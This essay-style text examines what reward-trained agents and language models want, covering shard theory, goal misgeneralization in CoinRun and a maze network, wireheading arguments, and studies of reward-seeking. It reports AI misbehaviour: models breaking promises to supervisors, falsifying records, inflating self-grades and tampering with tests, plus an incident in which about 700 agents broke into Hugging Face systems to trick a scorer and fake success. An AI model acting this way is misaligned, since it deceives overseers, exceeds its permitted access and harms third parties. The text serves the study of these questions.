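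A curiosity bonus has no satiation point. The bonus for each room fades as the room becomes familiar, but exploring twenty rooms doesn't reduce the bonus for an equally unfamiliar twenty-first. A full stomach, by contrast, makes all food less rewarding until hunger returns.

An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss shows how closely appetites fit Schroeder's definition. Experimenters gave a new key to thirsty animals that had already learned to peck a key for water. For one group, the new key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube. Only the animals that got water in the mouth started using the new key. Yet in related tests, the animals stopped seeking water after receiving a certain total amount by either route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the reward depends on what the animal's senses indicate about a drink's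 effect, not on the effect itself. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which contains no calories. So the animal's representation of water, which can be mistaken, drives the learning.

The result fits poorly with Schroeder's claim that a hungry person wants stable bodily levels for their own sake. Water in the stomach brings a thirsty animal closer to its set point, but it did not reinforce anything. By his definition, then, these animals wanted to drink for its own sake. This agrees with Matthen's view in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is an underived desire to eat. Butlin takes the opposite view in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*.

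A desire doesn't have to be satiable, since people can want knowledge or money without limit. Schroeder's requirement that intrinsic desires be stable fits curiosity better than hunger, because the rule for rewarding novelty stays fixed while hunger comes and goes.

It also doesn't matter that hunger, unlike curiosity, serves a bodily need. Singh and colleagues simulated creatures whose fitness depended only on eating, and searched for the reward functions that made them fittest. In one world, thirst prevented the creatures from eating. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalized thirst, although drinking did not directly add to fitness. In another world, food was always in closed boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a creature's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes for its own sake, so the creatures opened them long before there was any food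 and were ready when it came. Evolution could have given animals both appetites and curiosity in this way, because both helped them survive.

The creatures with the boxes also show that a reward for play can have a specific object. Their reward depended on whether a box was half open, which was part of the state they learned from. On the reward theory, the case that they wanted to open boxes is stronger than the case that an agent in front of a noisy television wants novelty.

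## Shard theory, on which reward shapes circuits and is not itself the goal

Schroeder explains reward in terms of desire, so on his theory juice rewards a monkey because the monkey wants it. *Shard theory*, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, instead explains desire in terms of reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that reinforcement has formed and that particular contexts activate. When a woman sees a friend smile, for example, her brain's reward centre responds, and this strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit him or tell him a joke. She becomes more likely to have such thoughts, and this tendency is a shard.

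The research program aims to explain how a learner's rewards determine the values it ends up with, and the overview *Shard Theory* applies the program to people as well as machines.

### How reward builds a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that learns to seek juice. At first the baby has reflexes and a reward circuit that responds to sugar, but no interest in juice pouches. Then it happens to grab a pouch and gets juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led up to it, including the tendency to reach for things that look like the pouch. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach for it. If the pouch is further away, the baby may crawl to it, and the reward then strengthens crawling towards juice as well.

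Once the baby can predict the results of its actions, the juice shard can also affect the baby's plans. Pope and Turner describe it as "bidding" for plans that end in juice, while other shards bid for other plans. When nothing brings juice to mind, the juice shard has no effect.

The same thing can happen in a program. Suppose a program reaches for a pouch 20% of the time when one is in view, and on one occasion it reaches and receives a reward. With the simplest policy-gradient method and a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of reaching to 36%, a reward of 2 raises it to 55%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The reward only sets the size of the change. It is not part of the program's input, so the program can learn from it without representing it.

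### Why the reward would not become the goal

Turner used this picture to argue, also in 2022, that reward is not what trained agents aim at. He was answering the view that a sufficiently clever agent trained on reward will want reward above all, and so will try to seize the button with which its trainers deliver it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to it.
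2. When an agent earns reward, those computations are mostly about the task, such as recognizing a piece of rubbish and picking it up, and rarely about reward.
3. So training mostly strengthens dispositions directed at the task.
4. An agent that cares about the task, and understands that pressing the button would change what it cares about, has a reason not to press it.
5. So agents trained on reward will not usually come to value reward above everything else.

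The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In Turner's example, a man eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward. If he went because the shop was nearby and his friends were fun, the reward strengthens those thoughts. If he went because he expected the pizza to activate his reward circuitry, the reward strengthens that thought instead, and he becomes a little more like someone who lives for reward. So on this argument, an agent trained on reward could come to want it, but it won't necessarily do so.

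Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that have this as their aim. Training also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red thing around, then training selects for reaching red things too.

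Another objection is based on proofs that some learning algorithms must end up with the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that the learner tries every action often enough. If they applied to people, anyone whose brain would respond strongly to cocaine would end up travelling across the world to get it, even without having tried it. Real learners avoid many actions, so we cannot use the proofs to predict what they will want.

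Schroeder can accept Turner's conclusion. On Schroeder's theory, Juan wants his dance partner's approval, not the burst of dopamine that follows her smile. To want the burst itself, Juan would have to represent it, and that representation would have to help produce a learning signal.

### A network that looks for cheese

Turner later supervised an experiment on what a trained network pursues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. Mini and colleagues then used mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. The network went to the cheese in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the top-right corner in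 others, and reached neither in a few.

Among about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point, the network reached the cheese in 71.4%. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, correctly predicted whether the network would get the cheese in 82.4% of cases. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even when the walking distance was the same. This is hard to explain if the network only compares route lengths, but it would be expected if the sight of nearby cheese activates a shard.

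The researchers also looked inside the network. About halfway through it are 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

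Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel, was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the channels represent where the cheese is. Editing them seems to work the way a friend's persuading Nora that the tea is in the garage does. She goes to the garage because her belief has changed, while her desire has stayed the same. In another test, the researchers subtracted from the network's activity the difference that the presence of cheese normally makes. The network then became much less likely to go for the cheese, but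 often this was equivalent to stopping it from seeing the cheese. If the difference measured how much the network wanted cheese, adding it might be expected to make the network go for the cheese more often, but it did not.

The experiment is good evidence that one network can pursue different things in different situations. It is weaker evidence about what a shard is, because the edits did not change whatever makes the network go where the channels indicate the cheese is.

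### Later work on what trained agents pursue

Reward can strengthen more than simple tendencies like reaching for a pouch. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent was model-free, but the researchers found plans in its internal activity, and changing the plans changed its behaviour. The plans emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time. So a shard could in principle include a search through possible futures.

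Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether an agent's past rewards determine what it pursues. They trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Most then had a second stage of training with another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents tended to go for objects that shared features, especially shape, with the ones they had earned reward for. Features from the first stage still attracted them after the second, even when those features no longer brought reward.

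Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. Suppose that the level is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training with a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. In the second stage, the reward is for a black cross, which is already worth 2 because it is a cross. The missing 2 is divided between cross and black:

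| | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After stage 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The model predicts that the agent will prefer a red cross, even though it has just earned all its rewards for black ones. If the stages were reversed, the model would predict a preference for black. The full model, in which features can have different learning rates, predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. But a version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study also used only one kind of agent and one type of maze.

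These preferences were more consistent than the name "shard" suggests. Brown and Young gave each object a single score. In about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. An agent with many shards may therefore still have something close to a single ranking of what it likes.

Language models can be attracted to irrelevant things too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in a grid described in text. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves that were not on a shortest route were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so,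 the attraction works like a shard, but it may have come from pretraining on text and not from reward.

Arghal and colleagues could also read the goal's approximate position from the model's internal activity. Changing this activity in one layer did not affect the model's moves, but changing it in every layer at once did. The evidence that these representations guide the model is therefore weaker than the evidence for the cheese channels.

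### Which comes first

On Schroeder's theory, if representations of a sweet taste produce a learning signal in the baby, it wants that taste before it has learned anything about juice. On shard theory, by contrast, the baby starts with a reward circuit and no values, and comes to value juice after the circuit has responded to it often enough.

Schroeder and the shard theorists could both be right about the facts. The baby has something that determines what counts as a reward, and it later acquires dispositions that rewards have strengthened. Schroeder calls the first "desire", and shard theorists are interested in the second. Shard theory assumes, without explaining why, that sugar and smiles trigger reward, and Schroeder's definition does not explain how a new thing, such as a friend's happiness, comes to reward a person.

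Shard theory and Schroeder's theory disagree when a person's shards don't match what their reward system responds to. Suppose a man went to football matches with his father for years. His father has died, and matches no longer produce any positive learning signal in him, but he still plans his weekends around them. On shard theory he still values the matches, at least until the shard weakens. Schroeder would say that he no longer wants to go for its own sake and is acting from habit or for some other reason. Marge, by contrast, had never tried frog legs. Her reward system was ready to respond to them, but she had no shard for them, so on shard theory she did not yet value them. Pober's revised theory agrees with shard theory about Marge, because an expectation of reward, like a shard, usually depends on earlier rewards.

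Shard theory may also put too much weight on reinforcement. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) asks whether the theory is true of humans and finds that it resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on how the brain learns values. Schroeder's theory allows for one such influence, since what a person already wants determines what rewards her.

### Whether shards are desires

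On an action-based theory, the maze network arguably wants cheese. Some of its internal states track the cheese's location, somewhat as beliefs would, and it tends to go to the location they represent. This is more flexible than Radioman's habit of turning on whatever radio he comes across.

On the original reward theory, the network has no such desire because, as with the agent that fetches a key, the reward came from the game regardless of what the network represented. The revised theory does not count the shard as a desire either, because a shard is a tendency to act and not a prediction of reward.

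A shard theorist could reply that shards do drive learning, because they lead the agent to the events that reinforce them. The juice shard leads the baby to juice, the juice brings reward, and the reward strengthens the shard. So the baby's representations of juice contribute to a learning signal through the baby's actions. Some shards, such as one against killing people, don't lead to any particular event that would reinforce them.

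If this indirect contribution were enough for desire, an agent would count as wanting far too many things. To reach the cheese, the network must also represent the walls, and those representations help it earn reward in the same way, but it would be odd to conclude that the network wants walls.

If researchers made the maze network represent cheese in an empty corner during training, it would go there and get no reward, just as an agent that fetches keys gets none from a picture of a key.

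A critic would change this. If a critic used the same channels and had learned to expect a reward of 0.9 whenever cheese seemed close, the false cheese would produce an error of about +0.9 when it appeared and about −0.9 when the reward failed to come. A representation of cheese would then drive learning directly, but through an expectation of reward, so the representation would count as a desire on Pober's theory but not on Schroeder's.

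An agent that understands its own training could influence its learning more deliberately. Many people refuse to try heroin because they don't want to become addicts, and Turner expects clever agents to avoid the reward button for a similar reason. These people control which rewards they receive, but heroin would still reinforce its own use if they tried it. To meet Schroeder's definition, caring about something would have to affect what produces the learning signal, as it might in a model that grades its own answers and learns from the grades.

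### Agents that pursue reward

Turner's argument is about model-free agents trained with policy gradients. Critics point out that some other agents choose plans by calculating which will bring the most reward, and these agents do seem to aim at reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, but doubts that it will be true of anything people build. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that even an agent that plans with a learned model will usually want things in the world it models, not the reward signal.

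Language models are a more serious problem for the second premise, that agents rarely think about reward when they earn it. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its feedback training begins, so it may well think about reward, and feedback training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since withdrawn this part of his argument and now considers it more likely that a model could come to seek reward. The comparison with evolution has the same weakness, because a language model can think about its score, while almost no animal can think about spreading its genes.

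He still holds that most reported cases of "reward hacking" do not involve wanting reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program, so that the program passes its tests without doing the work, has found an unintended way to complete the task and need not care about the score. These motives are difficult to distinguish by behaviour alone, and even a model that writes that it wants a high reward may mean only that it wants to do well.

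Shard theory could still be true if a model wanted reward above all, since reward can strengthen thoughts about reward as easily as thoughts about rubbish. This makes the general theory hard to test, but Turner's prediction is easier because he has specified what would refute it. Researchers would have to train a system by ordinary reinforcement learning, without telling it to maximize reward, and find that it chose a higher reward over completing the task in more than 70% of clear choices, across many kinds of task. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with the program that calculates it.

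## What a desire formed by reward is a desire for

A desire is always a desire for something, which philosophers call its *content*. Whatever brings a learner reward usually comes along with other things, and the learner may come to want one of those instead. So even the agent that fetches a key, which got reward only for picking up the key, may have come to want something else. The best-known example comes from a video game.

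### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

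The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. They may have wanted the coin, the right-hand end of the level or the reward signal, and their success in training is consistent with all three.

No amount of this training could distinguish a desire for the coin from a desire for the right-hand end. Suppose a second team had wanted agents that run to the end, and had written a reward function that gave a reward of 10 for getting there. If the two teams kept everything else the same, including the random numbers, every run would earn the same reward under both functions, so every update would be the same and the teams would end up with identical networks. Nor could the training distinguish either desire from a desire for the reward signal, because every successful run also brought reward.

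### What the agent pursues when the candidates come apart

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what brought it reward.

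How often an agent gets the moved coin is weak evidence of whether it wants the coin, because a figure running to the right will touch some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A better method is to ask how probable an agent's behaviour would be under each candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues mention the common assumption that an agent takes a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the reward the path would earn under that goal. Suppose each level has two paths, success is worth 2 and failure 0, and we initially think the coin and the end of the level are equally likely to be the goal.

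In a training level, one path leads to the coin at the end and the other leads into a pit. An agent takes the first path with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, whether its goal is the coin or the end. However many of these levels we watch, the probability of each goal stays at 0.5. In a test level, one path stops at the coin and the other bypasses the coin and leads to the end. An agent pursuing the coin takes the second path with probability 0.12, while an agent pursuing the end takes it with probability 0.88. If we see the agent run to the end once, the probability that the end is its goal rises to 0.88, and if we see it twice, to 0.98.

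This calculation depends on the list of candidates. The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than the end itself. To test this, the researchers let the figure pass through the wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. So "moving right" describes the agents better than "reaching the wall" does, but no test can rule out every possible candidate.

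The method also assumes that the agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing the hypothesis that a policy pursues a goal with the hypothesis that it is a *device*, which reacts to situations without aiming at anything. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to the place where its goal used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so one could still regard the CoinRun agent as a skilful version of Radioman, with a disposition to go right and no desire to be anywhere.

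Small changes in training can greatly change what an agent pursues. When the coin was in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level.

When the training data fit more than one goal, the goal an agent learns depends on which is easiest for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, were attracted more by shape than by colour. Agents may also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another game, agents got reward for opening chests and needed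 a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### What triggers reward, and what the agent expects to be rewarding

On Schroeder's theory, the content of a desire comes from the representations that contribute to the learning signal. In CoinRun, touching the coin triggered the reward and reaching the end did not, which seems to suggest that the agent desires the coin. But the reward came from the game, so on the original theory this agent, like the basic key agent, has no desires.

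Engineers could instead use the output of a detector as the agent's reward. The detector would be a network trained on pictures of the training levels to recognize a successful ending, and it might learn to respond to the coin, to the wall behind it or to both. If it responds to the wall, we could say that the agent wants to reach walls, or that it wants coins and mistakes walls for them. Schroeder's definition doesn't settle which description is right, because it doesn't include a theory of representation.

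His theory does give some reason to doubt that the agent desires the reward signal itself. The agent gets only the picture on the screen from the game, so it cannot represent the signal as something separate from the events that bring it.

Pober's theory makes the critic, which predicts reward, the relevant part of the system. Pober describes the reward system as storing a value for each type of object it has encountered. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels where the figure could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall.

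If the critic's prediction is a desire, the agent wants to be next to the wall, yet it runs straight through the wall. This happens because the critic was used only to train the policy, and its predictions have no effect on what the agent does during a game. That is a problem for Pober, whose main reason for placing desire in expected reward is that the expectation comes early enough to cause action. An agent that chose its moves by their expected value would presumably stop at the wall, so the problem would not arise for it.

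### What the agent's states were selected to track

*Teleosemantic* theories hold that a mental state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection favored hearts that did so, and on these theories mental states get their functions in a similar way. Dretske's account of the bird that learns to peck at red pellets is also teleosemantic, but in it the functions come from learning instead of evolution.

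The standard puzzle for these theories is a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves past. In the frog's natural habitat, most of these things are flies. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's state is about food, because snapping helps the frog only when it catches food. Karen Neander holds that it is about small, dark, moving things, because the function of the frog's visual system is to detect them.

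The same choice arises in CoinRun. Training strengthened the states that send the figure right because going right led to the end of the level, because the coin was at the end, and because touching the coin brought reward. Each explanation is true and corresponds to one of the three candidates, so teleosemantics needs a principle for choosing among them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* may help. He describes a toy in which balls of various sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, so only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, since a large green ball would get stuck. Similarly, CoinRun's training selected runs to the right-hand end, but it selected them for touching the coin.

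On this version of teleosemantics, the agent wants the coin, and the identical network that the second team trained wants to reach the end. To find out what a machine wants, we would have to examine both the machine and its training. Schroeder does not want a creature's history to matter to whether it has a desire, but he could accept that its history matters to what the desire is for.

This result is a problem because it makes the desire useless for prediction. Someone who believed that the agent wanted coins would wrongly expect it to turn back for a coin it had passed. A teleosemanticist can answer that frogs also snap at things that aren't food, and that both the frog and the agent succeed in the conditions that shaped them. This explains why the agent's behaviour is a mistake, but the desire for coins still doesn't help us predict what the agent will do next.

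### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Some philosophers would say that the question about the agent has no deeper answer. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a vending machine that is built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that it can't distinguish from a quarter. At first we might say that the machine mistakes the local coin for a quarter. Once its new owners rely on it to accept the local coin, it seems just as reasonable to say that it detects local coins. Dennett thinks that no further fact about the machine settles what its internal state is really about, and that our own mental states are no different in principle.

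This view is plausible for the CoinRun agent after ordinary training. A baby that has only had juice from a red cup may not yet want the juice rather than the cup, or the cup rather than the juice. It wants something it has never had to divide into parts. When the juice comes in a blue cup, the baby's reaction may be the start of a more definite desire rather than evidence of one it already had. The 2% of levels with moved coins could likewise give the agent an occasion to distinguish things it had treated as one.

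The content of a desire can be indeterminate among some candidates and still clearly exclude others. The coin had no discernible effect on the critic, so the critic's state is a poor candidate for a desire for coins on any theory based on what a state responds to. The agent trained with 2% of its levels changed went for the coin, and it would be unreasonable to insist that it might have wanted the right-hand end.

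Indeterminate content also doesn't rule out a desire. Schroeder's definition refers to representations of P, which suggests a definite P, but he could allow P to be something as vague as "being where the coin is". People's desires are often vague too. A man who wants to get away for a while may have no preference between the sea and the mountains until he has to book a ticket.

### Whether a capable learner would want reward itself

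Textbooks often describe the learner as wanting the third candidate, reward. Abel and colleagues quote a passage in which Sutton and Barto describe such a learner as constantly trying to get more of it. The field's *reward hypothesis* is the related idea that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of reward. Abel and colleagues point out that this holds only for preferences that meet five formal conditions. One condition is that, for any two outcomes, the agent must prefer one or value them equally, which excludes someone who finds a walk on the beach and a good breakfast incomparable.

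Even when a designer can express a goal perfectly as reward, the trained agent may not have that goal. This happened in CoinRun, where the reward was exactly right for an agent meant to collect coins. The hypothesis is about which goals designers can express as reward, so we can't use it to predict what an agent will want.

Several researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable learner would seek reward itself, even at the expense of whatever the reward was for. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through wires. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", which changes what the agent observes. They argued that an ideal reward-maximizing agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward, regardless of what was happening outside.

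Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced agents would probably reach this conclusion from ordinary experience. Applied to a much cleverer player of CoinRun, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent learns a model of the world and chooses the plan that it predicts will bring the most reward.
2. Its experience fits the hypothesis that touching coins brings reward, but it equally fits the hypothesis that reward comes whenever a certain counter in the computer goes up.
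3. The agent can't rule out the second hypothesis by collecting more coins, because the counter goes up each time.
4. If the second hypothesis is true, controlling the counter would bring far more reward than collecting coins.
5. So the agent has a reason to try to control the counter.

The agent doesn't need to think the second hypothesis likely. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 10%. Collecting coins will bring 10 units of reward whichever hypothesis is true, while taking over the counter will bring 1,000 if the second is true and nothing otherwise. Taking over the counter then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 10 for collecting coins.

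The argument's weak point is its first premise, which already assumes that the agent evaluates plans by their reward. An agent that evaluated plans by how many coins they would get could accept the other premises and still leave the counter alone, since a high number on a counter isn't a coin. The argument shows how an agent that wants reward would behave, but not that training on reward produces such an agent. In 2016, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed building agents that treat reward as evidence about which outcomes are valuable. Such an agent has a reason not to tamper, just as a student who wants to know whether she understands calculus has no reason to forge her mark.

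The CoinRun results nevertheless support the argument in one respect. Moving some of the coins taught the agents to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end, because reaching the end no longer always brought reward. More varied training could not correct an agent that pursued reward itself, because that agent would always do at least as well as one that pursued what the designers intended, provided that it knew what brought reward. This doesn't show that an agent will learn to pursue reward, and the CoinRun agent could not have done so because it could not represent reward.

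The problem is especially clear for a language model that learns from its own grades. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats each action as an answer paired with a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. If accurate grades would average 0.6, a model that grades honestly gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that always gives itself a 1 gets 1, even for nonsense. In the experiments, models did inflate their grades.

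Such a model may just have acquired a habit of writing a high number, so we can't conclude that it wants high grades. The more serious difficulty is with the desire to answer well, which the original reward theory might attribute to the model. The grade represented a good answer only because it tended to be higher for better answers. If the model comes to give every answer a 1, the grade no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so training may destroy the representation on which the desire depended.

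### Language models and their graders

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading, so it can represent its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models pursue a grader's approval or what their developers intend. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Behaviour usually doesn't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

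They separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

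The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model had to falsify records to succeed, gave a similar result.

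Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs, leave its supposed desire unchanged, and observe what it does, just as we might persuade Nora that the tea is in the garage and see where she goes.

The researchers tested the method on models whose aims they knew and found that giving a model a belief about the grader alone wasn't enough. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When they gave it documents about a fictional EU law on programming style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. The documents in the main experiment therefore put the grader and the leadership in direct conflict. With that change, the method correctly identified which authority each of three test models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

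The method also distinguished models that had learned to cheat from their original versions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in a way that led it to tamper with the tests. On a harmless matter of programming style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original model and 15 in the cheating version. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks. In a related study, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer and found that the models then acted on those preferences.

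The evidence has several weaknesses. The o3 results come from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was weak or uncertain on some of these tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

It is also unclear what these models want, if they want anything. A student who studies an examiner's tastes may care about the examiner's approval for its own sake, or she may just want the degree. Højmark and colleagues likewise distinguish *terminal* from *instrumental* reward-seeking, and they say their definition covers both. So the promise-breaking model may want approval for its own sake, or it may want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding being changed by further training. Most theories of desire, including Schroeder's, treat these as very different states.

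The experiment best fits an action-based theory, since it shows how the model's beliefs and dispositions together produce its actions. It doesn't show that the model has a desire in Schroeder's sense, because the model's belief about the grader affects its reward only through its answers. It also doesn't show what any critic predicted.

Other findings suggest that models represent their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation helped it to get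 reward. But the maze network's representations of walls also helped it to get reward, so this alone does not show that the model wants the grader's approval.

Testing such models is difficult because a test is also a kind of grading. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to follow users' preferences because it thought graders would reward that choice. From its behaviour alone, the model seems to care more about users than about graders.

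### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents had written to themselves and to one another. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

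METR used AI systems to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
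| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The primary motive was to understand the scorer or get its code for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' beliefs about the scorer are more revealing than the labels. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the piece of data that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for a way to make a false success look genuine. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents were pursuing a result that they believed the scorer would accept. If they had wanted only the proof, they could have stopped on the first evening, and if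 they had wanted to do the task as its designers intended, they would not have tried to fake a success.

When a task is possible, solving it usually also satisfies the scorer, so it is hard to tell which of the two these agents are after. An impossible task separates the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, because an agent can still satisfy the scorer but cannot solve the task. An agent that pursued solutions for their own sake could have reported that the task had none.

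Wanting to pass is not the same as wanting the reward signal. None of the motives in METR's list concerns a signal that changes an agent's weights, and an agent may aim to pass because it equates passing with completing the task. Some of the agents' behavior would also be strange if each wanted only its own score. Some ran experiments for the others that were likely to ruin their own attempts, though they sometimes had little to lose. One agent reasoned that its own prospects were probably "already near zero". Others gave help that they expected to bring them nothing, because it might be useful to their "peers". Such an agent may have wanted a passing score for the whole group, or it may have joined a collective effort without a settled view of whose success it wanted.

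## Whether a model keeps its desires once its weights are frozen

Nearly all the language models people use are frozen, meaning their weights stopped changing before release, so what one user writes doesn't change how the model responds to the next. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning, and a frozen model seems to have stopped learning. Even if feedback training gave a model a desire to be helpful, the model would have lost that desire by release, although it would still answer as it did at the end of training.

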